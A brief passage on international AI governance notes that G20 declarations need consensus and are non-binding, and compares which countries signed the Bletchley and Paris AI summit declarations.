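The G20 works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, and its declarations are not legally binding. China may not be the main obstacle, since it signed the declarations of both the Bletchley AI summit in 2023 and the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain signed only the first.
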